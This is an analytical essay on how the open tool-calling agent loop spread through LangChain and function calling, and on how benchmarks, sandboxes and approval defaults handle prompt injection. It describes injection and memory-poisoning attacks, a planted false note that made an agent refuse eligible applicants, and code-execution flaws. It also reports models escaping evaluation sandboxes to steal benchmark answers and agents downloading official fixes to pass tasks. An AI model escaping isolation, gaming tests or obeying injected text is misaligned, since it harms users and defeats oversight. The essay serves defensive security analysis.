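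Until then, developers had put examples of the format in the prompt and hoped the model would stick to it. Function calling built the format into the model itself. Other providers followed, and LangChain made function calling its preferred method. Eight months after the ReAct paper, it was normal to illustrate a tool call with an action that affects other people. One example in The Decoder's report on the launch is `send_email`, a function that takes a recipient and the text of the message.

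Function calling made the open loop more reliable for every later developer, which is the kind of increasing return that Arthur modelled. It does not require an open loop, however, since a program can request one tool call, check it and stop.

The meaning of "ReAct" also changed. Chase observed in 2024 that developers building "ReAct-style" agents often left out the explicit thoughts, because models had learned to reason without being prompted to. Those thoughts were what Yao and colleagues had added to earlier work, so the name often came to mean only the part they had taken from it.

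### Two years away from the plain loop

LangChain began to receive a lot of criticism around the summer of 2023. Some of it was about bugs and outdated documentation, but developers also wanted more control than the package gave them. "We traded power for ease of use", Chase wrote later. The high-level functions, some of which had prompts hidden inside them, helped people get started but got in the way when they tried to adapt an agent for real customers.

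His answer was LangGraph, a second framework that he launched in early 2024. It lets a developer define the agent's possible steps as a graph and decide where the model has a choice. By October 2024 LangChain had deprecated most of its old chains and agents, advising people to stop using them, and was recommending LangGraph for anything beyond a single model call. It kept one ready-made agent, with the same interface as the earlier ReAct agents.

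In the 2024 interview, Chase doubted that better models would eventually make the plain loop the best design. If step B should always follow step A, a developer can write that order into the program, which is cheaper and more dependable than hoping the model will follow it.

He had changed his mind by January 2026, when he gave the interview in Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*. Around June or July 2025, his team had noticed that Claude Code, Deep Research and Manus were taking off, and that all three just ran a model in a loop. He now said this had been the idea of agents from the beginning. He told VentureBeat that AutoGPT had done the same thing, but with models too weak for it.

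LangChain 1.0 followed in October 2025. Chase rebuilt the package around what he called the "core tool-calling loop that is now synonymous with 'agents'". In *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones*, Runkle (2025) describes the basic loop and promises no breaking changes before version 2.0. LangChain moved the older code to a separate package, `langchain-classic`. The function that follows the original ReAct paper is still there, but LangChain now labels it "not well-suited for production applications".

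This history suggests that the loop did not survive only because it came first. The best-known agent framework steered its users towards more structured designs for about two years, then returned to the loop after other companies' products had shown that it worked. Chase's change of mind is evidence for the loop's merits because he had a commercial interest in LangGraph and had predicted that structured designs would remain necessary.

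The loop's advantage in 2025 was real, but some of it came from earlier adoption. By then, model developers had spent two years training models to call tools. Chase said in 2026 that models and harnesses were evolving together. He thought, for example, that nobody could have known two years earlier that file access would work so well, because models had less training on it then. We therefore can't tell from the loop's success how well a different design would have worked with the same amount of training.

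### What people knew about prompt injection

The basic prompt injection attack was public before either the ReAct paper or LangChain. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence, and the model followed an instruction inside the sentence instead. The next day, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and compared it with SQL injection. He wanted an interface that would accept instructions and data separately, but he did not know whether anyone could build one on a language model.

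Four days later, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. Hackaday (2022), a technology site, covered the attack and the SQL comparison the same day, so the news reached beyond specialists. The early examples looked harmless, because a user who tricked a translation program into printing something silly mostly affected himself.

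In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that a malicious instruction could come from a third party, in a web page or email that the application retrieves. They named this indirect prompt injection. In one demonstration, a malicious email led the assistant to read the user's address book and forward the email to the contacts, so that it could spread from one assistant to the next. In another, the model saved part of the attack in its long-term notes and was infected again when a new session read them. The researchers used two OpenAI models, and for one of them they built the assistant with LangChain and ReAct prompting, a combination that had been available for only about two months.

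These demonstrations used prepared content and don't show how often such attacks would have worked against a real product. But the researchers also tested Bing Chat and found that text hidden in a web page could make it try to extract the user's name.

On 14 April 2023, Willison explicitly linked prompt injection to agents. He said that the ReAct pattern, AutoGPT and ChatGPT's plugins turned it from a curiosity into a dangerous vulnerability. On 2 May he repeated the warning in a webinar that LangChain organised and Chase hosted. He told the audience that any application built on a language model is susceptible by default (Willison, 2023, *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*). Chase asked him where developers should draw the line between a harmless chatbot and something that needs protection. Chase, LangChain's founder, therefore knew about the problem by 2 May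 at the latest and was helping to publicise it.

### The other designs on offer

Researchers had proposed other ways to connect models to tools, though mostly for reasons unrelated to security. The earliest was MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), which Karpas, Abend and colleagues at the Israeli company AI21 Labs described in *MRKL Systems* (May 2022). In MRKL, a trained router sends each request to the most suitable "expert", which may be a language model, a calculator or a database. The expert's output can go straight to the user or on to another expert.

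Their main experiment tested arithmetic. After training only on single-digit sums, their system passed the right numbers to a calculator for additions of up to nine digits, while GPT-3 by itself got only 25.5% of four-digit additions right. Karpas and colleagues argued that developers could add experts cheaply and that the answers would be easier to explain. They also listed "safe fallback" as a benefit, which meant sending requests with no matching expert to the general model, not protecting against attackers.

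ReWOO, from May 2023, was a more direct rival to the loop. A planner writes all the tool calls before any runs, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. A worker then runs the tools, and a solver reads the plan and the results and writes the answer. Xu and colleagues wanted to save money. In a ReAct loop, the program resends the whole context at every step, so the cost grows quickly. If the instructions and question take 1,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) and each step adds 200, a five-step loop sends 5 × 1,000 tokens for the instructions and question and (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 200 for accumulated results, or 7,000 in total. Planning first takes two model calls and at most about 3,000 tokens.

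On six public benchmarks with GPT-3.5, Xu and colleagues found that ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. This is a good result for planning, but on a narrow set of tasks, mostly questions that took only a few steps. On one trivia benchmark, the model scored higher with no tools (80.6%) than with ReWOO (66.6%) or ReAct (59.4%). A plan made in advance is less useful for debugging, where the next step depends on the result of the last test. The cost argument is also weaker now that companies such as OpenAI can reuse the computation for the repeated part of a prompt.

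ReWOO also protects against hijacking, a benefit its designers did not argue for. Its planner finishes before any tool runs, which gives the same protection as the programs that Piet and colleagues want models to write in advance.

Only Willison's design of 25 April 2023 was a response to prompt injection. He proposed one model that can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and another that reads the text but has no tools. He called his own solution "pretty bad", because it would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use. The dates line up as follows:

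| Date | Adoption of the loop | Warnings and other designs |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | | Karpas and colleagues propose MRKL |
| September 2022 | | Willison names prompt injection |
| October 2022 | ReAct paper; first LangChain release, without agents | |
| December 2022 | LangChain adds agents modelled on ReAct | |
| February 2023 | LangChain becomes a company | Greshake and colleagues demonstrate indirect prompt injection |
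| Spring 2023 | AutoGPT becomes popular | Willison warns about agents with tools, then proposes the two-model design |
| May 2023 | | LangChain's webinar on prompt injection; ReWOO |
| June 2023 | OpenAI releases function calling | OpenAI advises developers how to protect their applications |

### Ignored, postponed or left to developers

No evidence shows that anyone in this history compared the loop with a safer design before choosing it, but some did address the danger. Yao and colleagues contained it in their experiments and told other researchers to be careful. When OpenAI launched function calling, it acknowledged that output from an untrusted tool could lead a model to take unwanted actions. It said it was working on the problem and that, in the meantime, developers could use only trusted tools and ask the user to confirm any action with real-world impact. It is fair to say that OpenAI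 postponed a fix in the model and left protection to developers until then.

LangChain also left it to developers, and largely still does. Version 1.0 includes an optional component that pauses the agent so that a person can approve a tool call. Runkle describes this as essential for agents that send communications or interact with external systems, but developers have to add it themselves, and the introductory example doesn't include it. The early agents gave developers less help, and some LangChain components that ran model-written code had exploitable flaws.

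How much blame adopting the loop deserves depends on the date and on the kind of default. In December 2022 nobody had published an architecture that could resist prompt injection, and Willison, who had thought about the problem as much as anyone, said publicly that he didn't know how to solve it. Adopting the loop then was at most what Liebowitz and Margolis would call a second-degree mistake, one that is regrettable only in hindsight. By the following spring there was a demonstrated attack and a proposed defence, but the defence was untested and its inventor disliked it.

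Configuration defaults are harder to excuse. Restricting an agent to a few named sites, or requiring approval before it sent anything, needed no new research, and the ReAct experiments already restricted the agent in this way. Willison expected users to tire of approving actions and click "OK" to everything, which is roughly what happened later with Claude Code. That fatigue is a reason to limit the agent's tools as well, and it hardly justifies shipping with neither protection.

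The record doesn't show whether the people who wrote LangChain's first agents had read about prompt injection by December 2022, or whether they considered a router or a fixed plan before settling on ReAct. In his retrospectives, Chase explains his decisions in terms of ease of use, control and reliability, and doesn't mention attacks. But one is a birthday post and the other accompanied the news of a $125 million funding round, so the omission is weak evidence about what he discussed in 2022. Willison's note on function calling doesn't indicate that OpenAI considered another design before it trained its models for this one, though as an outsider he was unlikely to know.

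## How benchmarks favoured the open loop

LangChain returned to the plain loop in 2025 because other companies' products had shown that it worked. The loop may also have succeeded because researchers tested agents in a way that suited it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, and developers tend to keep whatever raises their score. An open loop lets the model take any available action at any step. If the score doesn't measure security, developers can end up with this design without ever having compared it with a safer one.

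### What the score leaves out

In most agent benchmarks, the organisers write the tasks and set up a disposable environment, such as a copy of a website. The agent works alone until it finishes or runs out of time or money. A program then checks the outcome, and the score is the share of tasks that passed.

Suppose an agent that can visit any website completes 80 of 100 tasks. Its developer then limits it to a list of approved sites, which would stop nine out of ten attempts to steal data. Four of the tasks it had completed need a site that isn't on the list, so its score falls to 76. The test includes no attempts to steal data, so the agent gets no credit for the added protection and ranks below the unrestricted version.

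Approval prompts fit even less well, because nobody is there to answer them. The harness can approve every request automatically, which makes the prompts pointless, or refuse every request, which fails any task that needs approval. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) noted in *AI Agents That Matter* that agent benchmarks test unsupervised work, while real products may ask the user to confirm important actions. They thought this could make agents look less useful than they are. In one experiment they cite, simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

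The same paper shows what happens when a score leaves out cost, which is easier to measure than risk. Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Calling the model again whenever its code failed, with a little more randomness each time, was about as accurate as the best of them. One of the three cost over 50 times as much as this method. None of the papers that introduced these agents had reported cost as a main result, so an expensive design had no disadvantage.

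A restriction can also raise a score if it prevents the agent's own mistakes. Benchmarks are biased against protections that help only when somebody attacks, or when an action does damage that the scoring program doesn't check for.

### SWE-bench: from special tools to a bare shell

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The agent receives a real issue from GitHub, such as a bug report, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best early system, which retrieved relevant files and had a model write the fix in one go, solved 3.8% of the tasks. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reached 12.47% with GPT-4 Turbo by using ReAct's cycle of thought, command and result. Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan worked on both the ReAct and SWE-agent papers.

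SWE-agent gives the model a Linux shell and adds special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The edit command rejects any change that introduces a syntax error. The team designed these commands by watching the agent attempt development tasks from SWE-bench, then tried different settings to see which scored best. On a 300-task subset, the finished agent solved 18.0%, compared with 11.0% for an agent with only the shell and 15.0% for a version without the syntax check. When a search tool showed results one at a time, the agent paged through every result, so its score fell to 12.0%, lower than with no search commands.

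Nobody could intervene during a run, which ended when the agent submitted a fix or had spent $4. Nobody attacked the agent either, although Yang and colleagues foresaw one kind of attack, in which someone publishes an unofficial copy of the benchmark containing an issue with instructions to build a keylogger. They responded by listing the official sources. This is reasonable for a fixed set of old issues, but it doesn't help a product that reads new ones, since anyone can file an issue on most public projects.

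The later mini-SWE-agent drops the special commands and has a single tool, the bash shell. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared it with Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark. With Claude Opus 5.5, on the 391 tasks they ran in all three, mini-SWE-agent solved 93.1%, OpenCode 93.4% and Claude Code 95.1%. Models had improved so much that they no longer needed the interface that made such a difference in 2024. But a shell is close to the broadest permission a harness can give, so a developer who wants a high score with little code now has good reason to start from one of the least restricted designs.

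### WebArena and Terminal-Bench

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and wrote 812 tasks for them. An agent can click, type, switch tabs and open addresses. Some tasks ask for information, while others involve actions such as placing an order or deleting a scammer's reviews, which a program can verify in the site's database. The researchers can reset every site to its starting state, so a mistaken purchase does no harm. In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%. According to *WebATLAS* (2025), many of the original tasks are impossible to complete, so some later studies use WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165 tasks.

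WebArena also shows that a benchmark doesn't have to favour the open loop. The leading agent in mid-2024, STeP, scored 35.8% using hand-written procedures for the benchmark's tasks. To open a user's profile on the forum, for example, it added a fixed ending to the web address. Kapoor and colleagues criticised this as brittle, because it would fail if the site changed its addresses. But the procedures left fewer decisions to the model. Developers can write such procedures when they know the tasks in advance, and the open loop has the advantage when tasks vary too much for that.

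Terminal-Bench tests agents at a command line. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, and each agent tries each task five times. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) counted 101 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard, based on 23 different harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex. That comes to nearly 45,000 attempts, far too many for a person to approve each command.

The table compares these benchmarks with AgentDojo, which does include an attacker.

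| Benchmark | What the agent can do | Can a person intervene? | Is there an attacker? | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with SWE-agent | Run Linux commands and edit files in a disposable container | No | No | Whether the project's tests pass |
| WebArena | Click, type and open pages on copied websites | No | No | Whether the answer or the final state of the site is right |
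| Terminal-Bench | Run commands in a terminal | No | No | The share of attempts that succeed |
| AgentDojo | Use simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools | No | Yes | Whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeed |

Benchmarks that score only task completion give the same score to very different failures. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. In logs from their own tests on nine benchmarks, they found agents doing things that would be disastrous in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong card.

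### How much the harness changes the score

Benchmarks can select one harness over another only if the harness affects the score, and large gaps between harnesses running the same model suggest that it does. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) report in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that GPT-4o solved 21.5% of its hard tasks with a harness made for the benchmark, but only 6.7% with AutoGPT. On SWE-Bench Mobile, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with OpenCode and 12% with Cursor. That gap is sixfold, but on 50 tasks it is the difference between one success and six.

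In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran a more controlled test by changing a few features of a single harness. The new version shortened old tool results when the context filled up, and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. But Lewis had restricted the model to a context of 20,480 tokens, which makes managing that space well unusually valuable.

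Liu and Han cast doubt on many of the other comparisons. Most of these run each combination of model and harness only once, yet earlier research had found that ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified could differ by up to 6 percentage points. Liu and Han therefore tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Some combinations did differ, with OpenCode scoring 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one model and 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with another.

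Harness design seems to matter most when the model is weak, the context is limited, or the harness and model are poorly matched. Benchmarks therefore probably influenced harnesses more in 2024 than they do now, at least for common coding tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that success rates differed by at most 8 points between three harnesses on the same model, but tokens used per solved task varied 40-fold. It also describes an "oversight tax" on anyone supervising an agent that spends many turns without editing a file or running a new command.

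These results are encouraging for people who want to add restrictions. *AgentBouncer* (2026) tested a system that monitors a coding agent's requests to the operating system and blocks suspicious ones. Without any attack, the guarded agent completed 72.94% of its tasks and the unguarded one 71.47%. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the protection made the agent less useful. We can't infer from this how a plan-first agent like ReWOO would do, nor can we from Liu and Han's study, since all three of their harnesses let the model choose its next command after reading the last result.

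### Benchmarks that include an attacker

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) noted that existing benchmarks for agents doing multi-step tasks included no explicit attacks. It introduced four simulated environments with 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending the user's security code to a stranger. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases.

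In each case, the attacker's text appears somewhere that an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as an email in the user's inbox. After the agent finishes, ordinary code examines the simulated accounts to see what changed. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge, because a successful injection might hijack the judge as well. The benchmark reports three numbers:

- **Benign utility** is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
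- **Utility under attack** is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of attack cases in which the attacker gets what they wanted.

An agent that refuses to do anything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, but its benign utility would also be zero. The restricted agent in the earlier example would still lose four points, but its developer could now show the security gained in return.

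In 2024 the tested models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded in under 25% of cases. Adding a separate attack detector reduced the success rate of attacks to 8%. More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. Debenedetti and colleagues expected others to add new attacks and defences. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that the benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations.

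Researchers still use AgentDojo widely. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers. *StepGuard* (2026) also used a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes helpful third-party instructions, so an agent can't do well on it just by ignoring every instruction it finds in a web page or email. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) scores harmful behaviour by coding agents but leaves out complex data theft.

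Security testing is much less common elsewhere. None of the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard includes an attacker. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 popular open-source agent projects and found that few had tests for attacks or for agents exceeding their permissions. Neither source covers the scores that companies publish when they release a new model, which probably influence developers more.

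### Did benchmarks set the defaults?

SWE-agent is the clearest case of a benchmark influencing a design, because its developers explain how they tuned it on SWE-bench tasks. *BOAD* (2025), a research project on teams of coding agents, later built its system on the SWE-agent framework. Liu and Han class mini-SWE-agent, which came from benchmark research, as a production harness alongside Claude Code and OpenCode. They also note that Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer, advertises its harness as scoring 2.4 points higher than Claude Code with the same model.

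The similarity between SWE-agent and commercial coding agents is weaker evidence of the benchmarks' influence. Claude Code and OpenCode also combine a shell with special tools for searching and editing files, but their makers could have taken this combination from the editors that programmers already use, as SWE-agent's designers partly did. Liu and Han also cite a study of one harness in which 35 consecutive releases together brought no significant gain in score and nearly doubled token use. Its developers were either not working mainly towards a higher benchmark score or not achieving one.

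These benchmarks also can't be the origin of the loop, because LangChain's first agents and OpenAI's function calling both came before WebArena (July 2023) and SWE-bench (autumn 2023). ReAct's experiments used earlier benchmarks, which may have helped it get noticed, but Chase didn't base LangChain's return to the loop on benchmark scores.

Benchmarks seem to have had even less influence on permission settings. Dai and colleagues identified 148 projects in which the model could run commands that change the host computer. Of these, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation control, and 103 had some sandboxing or isolation. Dai and colleagues recorded only whether the code contained such a feature, not whether it was on by default or worked. Still, it is unlikely that so many developers would have added approval controls if they cared only about benchmark scores.

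Benchmarks most likely strengthened a design that was already popular. Each new result gave developers more evidence about the open loop and little about its rivals. *ESAA* (Santos Filho, 2026), for example, proposes an agent that can't write to files directly. The model submits each change in a fixed format, and an ordinary program checks it before applying it. Santos Filho tested this design in two case studies, one of them still unfinished, but not on SWE-bench. A developer comparing it with mini-SWE-agent has a well-known score only for mini-SWE-agent.

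### Copying the harness without the container

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that the benchmarks included a strong protection. SWE-agent runs each task in a temporary Docker container, which separates the agent's files and programs from the rest of the machine. Yang and colleagues chose this because a model might delete someone's files. They acknowledged that a container is less secure than a virtual machine, but considered it sufficient for code that isn't designed to break out. BOAD kept the containers when it reused the framework. On this view, SWE-agent's design was sound, and the fault lies with anyone who runs the same loop outside a container on a laptop that holds private files.

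This reply is largely right about SWE-agent, but isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and other companies' systems. In one case, the agent broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and stole the benchmark's answers. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) notes that the evaluators had reduced the agents' usual safeguards, and advises engineers to assume that isolation can fail.

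In this case the product was safer than the test setup. Gertler and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that a production harness and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 100-fold in a test OpenAI developed after the incident. The figure is preliminary and applies only to that test, but it suggests that the harness can affect safety far more than it usually affects scores.

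A container also protects only what is outside it. In SWE-bench, the container holds public code and no secrets, but an agent used at work may need private code, login tokens and an internet connection. An attacker who can influence that agent doesn't have to break out of the container to steal the code.

Cutting off the network would prevent most such theft, and Liu and Han did this for a different reason. In early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked every connection except the one to the model. A commercial coding agent with the same restriction would be much harder to exploit, but it couldn't install a package or look up documentation.

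## Permissions, sandboxes and network access as shipped

Makers of commercial agents have to decide how much access an agent gets by default, and they have made different choices.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) made the widest comparison in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, which catalogues 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026. They drew on vendors' documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and public accounts of incidents. Two researchers independently coded a random fifth of the material and agreed on a set of categories, then one coded the rest and the other spot-checked it. Their results describe what vendors have published about their products, which may differ from what the products do.

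Fifteen of the 21 products ask for approval during a task, and 16 let people limit which tools, files or networks the agent can reach. The products differ more in what they allow by default. Wang and colleagues call a product default-open if it allows everything until the user restricts it, and default-closed if it denies everything until the user grants access. Aider, a command-line coding assistant with no sandbox, is default-open. Wang and colleagues class Codex as default-closed because it starts with network access off and a sandbox around the project's workspace. Cursor is in between, since it edits files automatically but asks before running shell commands.

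They also write that default-open designs were behind every public incident in their collection, but their examples are too mixed to support this. Besides Aider, they list Cursor's Auto-Run and the "YOLO" mode of GitHub's Copilot CLI, both of which skip approvals. Yet they class Cursor as partly open, and Copilot CLI as closed until the user trusts a directory. Auto-Run and YOLO mode are options a user can turn on, not the default settings.

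The table adds examples from LangChain's history and from the 157 open-source projects that Dai and colleagues reviewed.

| Setting | Safer default | Riskier default | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | Refuse to run it until a developer opts in | Run it with the application's own permissions | LangChain's data-analysis agents have refused since June 2024; Langflow's CSV agent ran it in versions up to 1.8.0rc2 |
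| Approval | Ask before commands and file changes | Act without asking | Cursor asks before shell commands but not before file edits |
| Files and network | Confine the agent to the project, with no network | Allow whatever the user can reach | Codex has the safer default; Aider has no sandbox |
| The agent's own interface | Require a login or token | Accept anyone who can connect | Cherry Studio checks a token on sensitive local routes; HexStrike AI has a route to the shell without a login |
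| Stored credentials | Keep keys out of commands, logs and replies | Let every tool inherit them | Gemini CLI has code to remove secrets from logs; 56 of 155 projects had no visible protection of this kind |

The protections in the last two rows exist in the code but may not be on by default.

### LangChain's code-running chains

Some of LangChain's early components ran whatever code the model wrote. The math chain, for example, had the model turn a question into a short Python program, ran the program and returned the answer. It used Python's `exec` function, which ran the program inside the application with its permissions. Anyone who could type a question could therefore try to get the model to write a program that did something other than arithmetic.

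The official record of this flaw dates from 5 April 2023. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. A security team at NVIDIA confirmed the flaw and two others like it. One let an attacker make a chain send requests from the server to addresses it should not contact, and the other allowed SQL injection through the database chain.

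Accounts differ on how quickly LangChain responded. NVIDIA reported that version 0.0.141 had fixed the exploit its team found in the math chain, although the web-request flaw still seemed exploitable in version 0.0.193. But in *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain*, a blog post from 10 July 2023, a developer complained that the math flaw had gone without an official mitigation since April. NVIDIA's account is more specific, but the developer was right about the underlying design, because another component, PALChain, was still passing the model's output to `exec`.

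The blog post described a proposed fix that would block imports and certain functions and limit the code's running time. The author expected it to help but not to eliminate the vulnerability, and wanted a proper sandbox. In October, OSV's *PYSEC-2023-194* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reported a way around LangChain's fix for PALChain. Filters that look for dangerous patterns in code or commands are often easy to evade, because there are many ways to write the same operation.

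LangChain had meanwhile started to separate its risky components from the rest. On 31 July 2023, it announced that it had moved every component with a CVE, a numbered public record of a security flaw, into a new package called `langchain_experimental` (LangChain, 2023). It explained that LangChain had begun as a highly experimental project and had included these components because they pushed the boundary of what was possible. In late October, LangChain also deprecated the Python-running agents in its main package, saying their code was safe only with appropriate sandboxing.

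Until June 2024, a developer who installed the experimental package still got unrestricted Python without any further step. The package then gained a setting called `allow_dangerous_code`, which is off by default. Unless a developer turns it on, the agent stops with an error that explains the danger. Yurtsev wrote in *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* that the change should make it obvious that these agents rely on running Python. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists the missing opt-in step in earlier versions as a vulnerability in its own right (*CVE-2024-38459*).

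Fourteen months passed between the first CVE and an opt-in that was fail-safe in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. Existing users only had to add one argument to their code to switch, so the delay is hard to explain by lock-in.

Turning on the setting doesn't create a sandbox. LangChain's *create_pandas_dataframe_agent*, a reference page for one of these agents, tells developers to provide one, but a developer who ignores that advice has the same unrestricted Python as before.

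Another product can also undo the default for its own users. Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, is partly built on LangChain. According to OSV's *GHSA-3645-fxcv-hqr4* (February 2026), Langflow's component for analysing spreadsheet files hardcoded `allow_dangerous_code` to true and gave users no way to turn it off. The advisory rates this flaw 9.8 as well. People who built an agent with that component got the 2023 default, and they never saw LangChain's error message because Langflow had already opted in for them.

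### What frameworks leave to the developer

The opt-in setting covers only a few of LangChain's agents. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK more broadly for six protections: a check between the model's plan and its execution, limits on each session's tools, validation of anything written to memory, security checks wherever data passes between components, authentication of messages between agents, and automatic monitoring that can intervene.

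Two raters found that none of the three frameworks had any of the six protections on by default. They scored all 18 combinations using documentation, source code and published security studies. Their agreement was good (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81), and a third person helped resolve the differences.

| Framework | On by default | Available with configuration | Absent |
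|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| AutoGPT | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Some of the criteria are demanding, so this result sounds worse than it is. OpenAI's framework fails on memory validation because it has no built-in memory, which is arguably the safer default. The raters also scored whether a mechanism existed, not how well it worked. Still, it matters that all three frameworks either leave the check before execution to the developer or offer none. LangChain 1.0 likewise makes its approval component optional.

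Hossain and colleagues also tested such a check in a simulated benefits office, built on LangChain, where an agent approved or refused claims. Without the check, all 100 of their attempts to make the agent read forbidden files, call unauthorised services or change protected files succeeded. The check, which allowed only listed tools and file locations, stopped every attempt and added about 0.13 milliseconds to each call.

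Computing time is therefore no reason to leave out the gate. The main difficulty is deciding which tools belong on the list, and a framework's maintainers can't do that for an application they have never seen. They could still ship an empty list, so that a developer has to name each tool the agent may use.

In a second experiment, on memory, the researchers stored one false policy note telling the agent to refuse low-income applicants from a particular region. The agent then wrongly refused every eligible applicant the note targeted, whether it ran on a small Qwen model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-4o. A validator that checked each note before storing it blocked the attack completely. However, one of its rules looked for notes that deny benefits to a particular group, so the result doesn't show how it would handle other kinds of false notes.

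### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts protect users only if users read them. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single request to Claude Code, such as "refactor the authentication module", can trigger dozens of prompts. Suppose a developer sees 50 prompts a day and one in every thousand is harmful. A harmful prompt then appears about once every 20 working days. Reading every prompt takes attention, and the developer would lose nothing by clicking "yes" to the other 999 without looking. The resulting tendency to approve prompts without reading them is called approval fatigue.

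Many permission prompts also give people little information to base a decision on. ChatGPT's actions and Manus, an agent that works in its own cloud computer, ask for permission with almost no context by default. Claude Code shows the raw command, which helps programmers but not most other people. It shows the exact changes when it edits a file, but prompts that show only a command are much more common across the products in the survey.

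Wang and colleagues compare this to browser security warnings, which they say users click through without reading more than 90% of the time. But the study they cite for that figure is about how professional security analysts view alarms, so it is poor support for the claim. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence because it used real approval prompts.

Vendors have tried several ways to ask users for permission less often. Many products offer an "always allow" button. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan at the start and review the finished code at the end. Other products let the agent act freely inside a sandbox and ask for approval only for actions outside it. Wang and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%, which would reduce the developer's 50 prompts a day to eight.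 The sandbox is the most attractive of these options because its limits stay in place when the user stops paying attention, but it works only if someone has set those limits correctly.

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe, and that all 21 products kept people involved through approvals, limits or written rules. That August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which gave most of the reviewing to a classifier. This is the clearest recent reversal of a coding agent's default, and it removes a human check. It is probably an improvement for users who had stopped reading the prompts, since the classifier caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did, but users who read each prompt carefully might be better off with the old default.

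### How a strict default drifts open

A product with a safe default can become much less safe within an hour. Suppose an agent starts with access to one project folder and no network, and has to ask for anything else. It needs a package, so the user allows network access for the session. It needs to run the tests, so the user chooses "always allow" for Python. Then it needs a settings file from another folder, so the user grants access to that folder.

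Each of these answers is reasonable, but together they let the agent run any Python program, read files outside the project and send data out without asking. If it then reads a web page with a hidden instruction, the "lethal trifecta" is complete. The user never agreed to that combination, and the product's documentation still correctly describes the default as strict.

Wang and colleagues found that most products let permissions grow during a session but not shrink. Their examples include the "always allow" history in Claude Code, the session-wide permissions in Copilot CLI and the dialogue for expanding the agent's access in Gemini CLI. In some products, users can narrow permissions by editing a settings file or an administrator's policy. Few products, if any, show how much the user has allowed so far.

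They also say that users rarely take permissions back. That is plausible, but it is their judgement, since they ran no user study. Anthropic's usage data shows how many Claude Code users had written standing rules to allow commands, but not how many later deleted one.

Some designs prevent this drift. Codex keeps the sandbox mode that the user chose at the start, and Manus keeps its cloud computer isolated throughout. But a user who chose too narrow a boundary may have to start again, and may then choose a much wider one to avoid another interruption.

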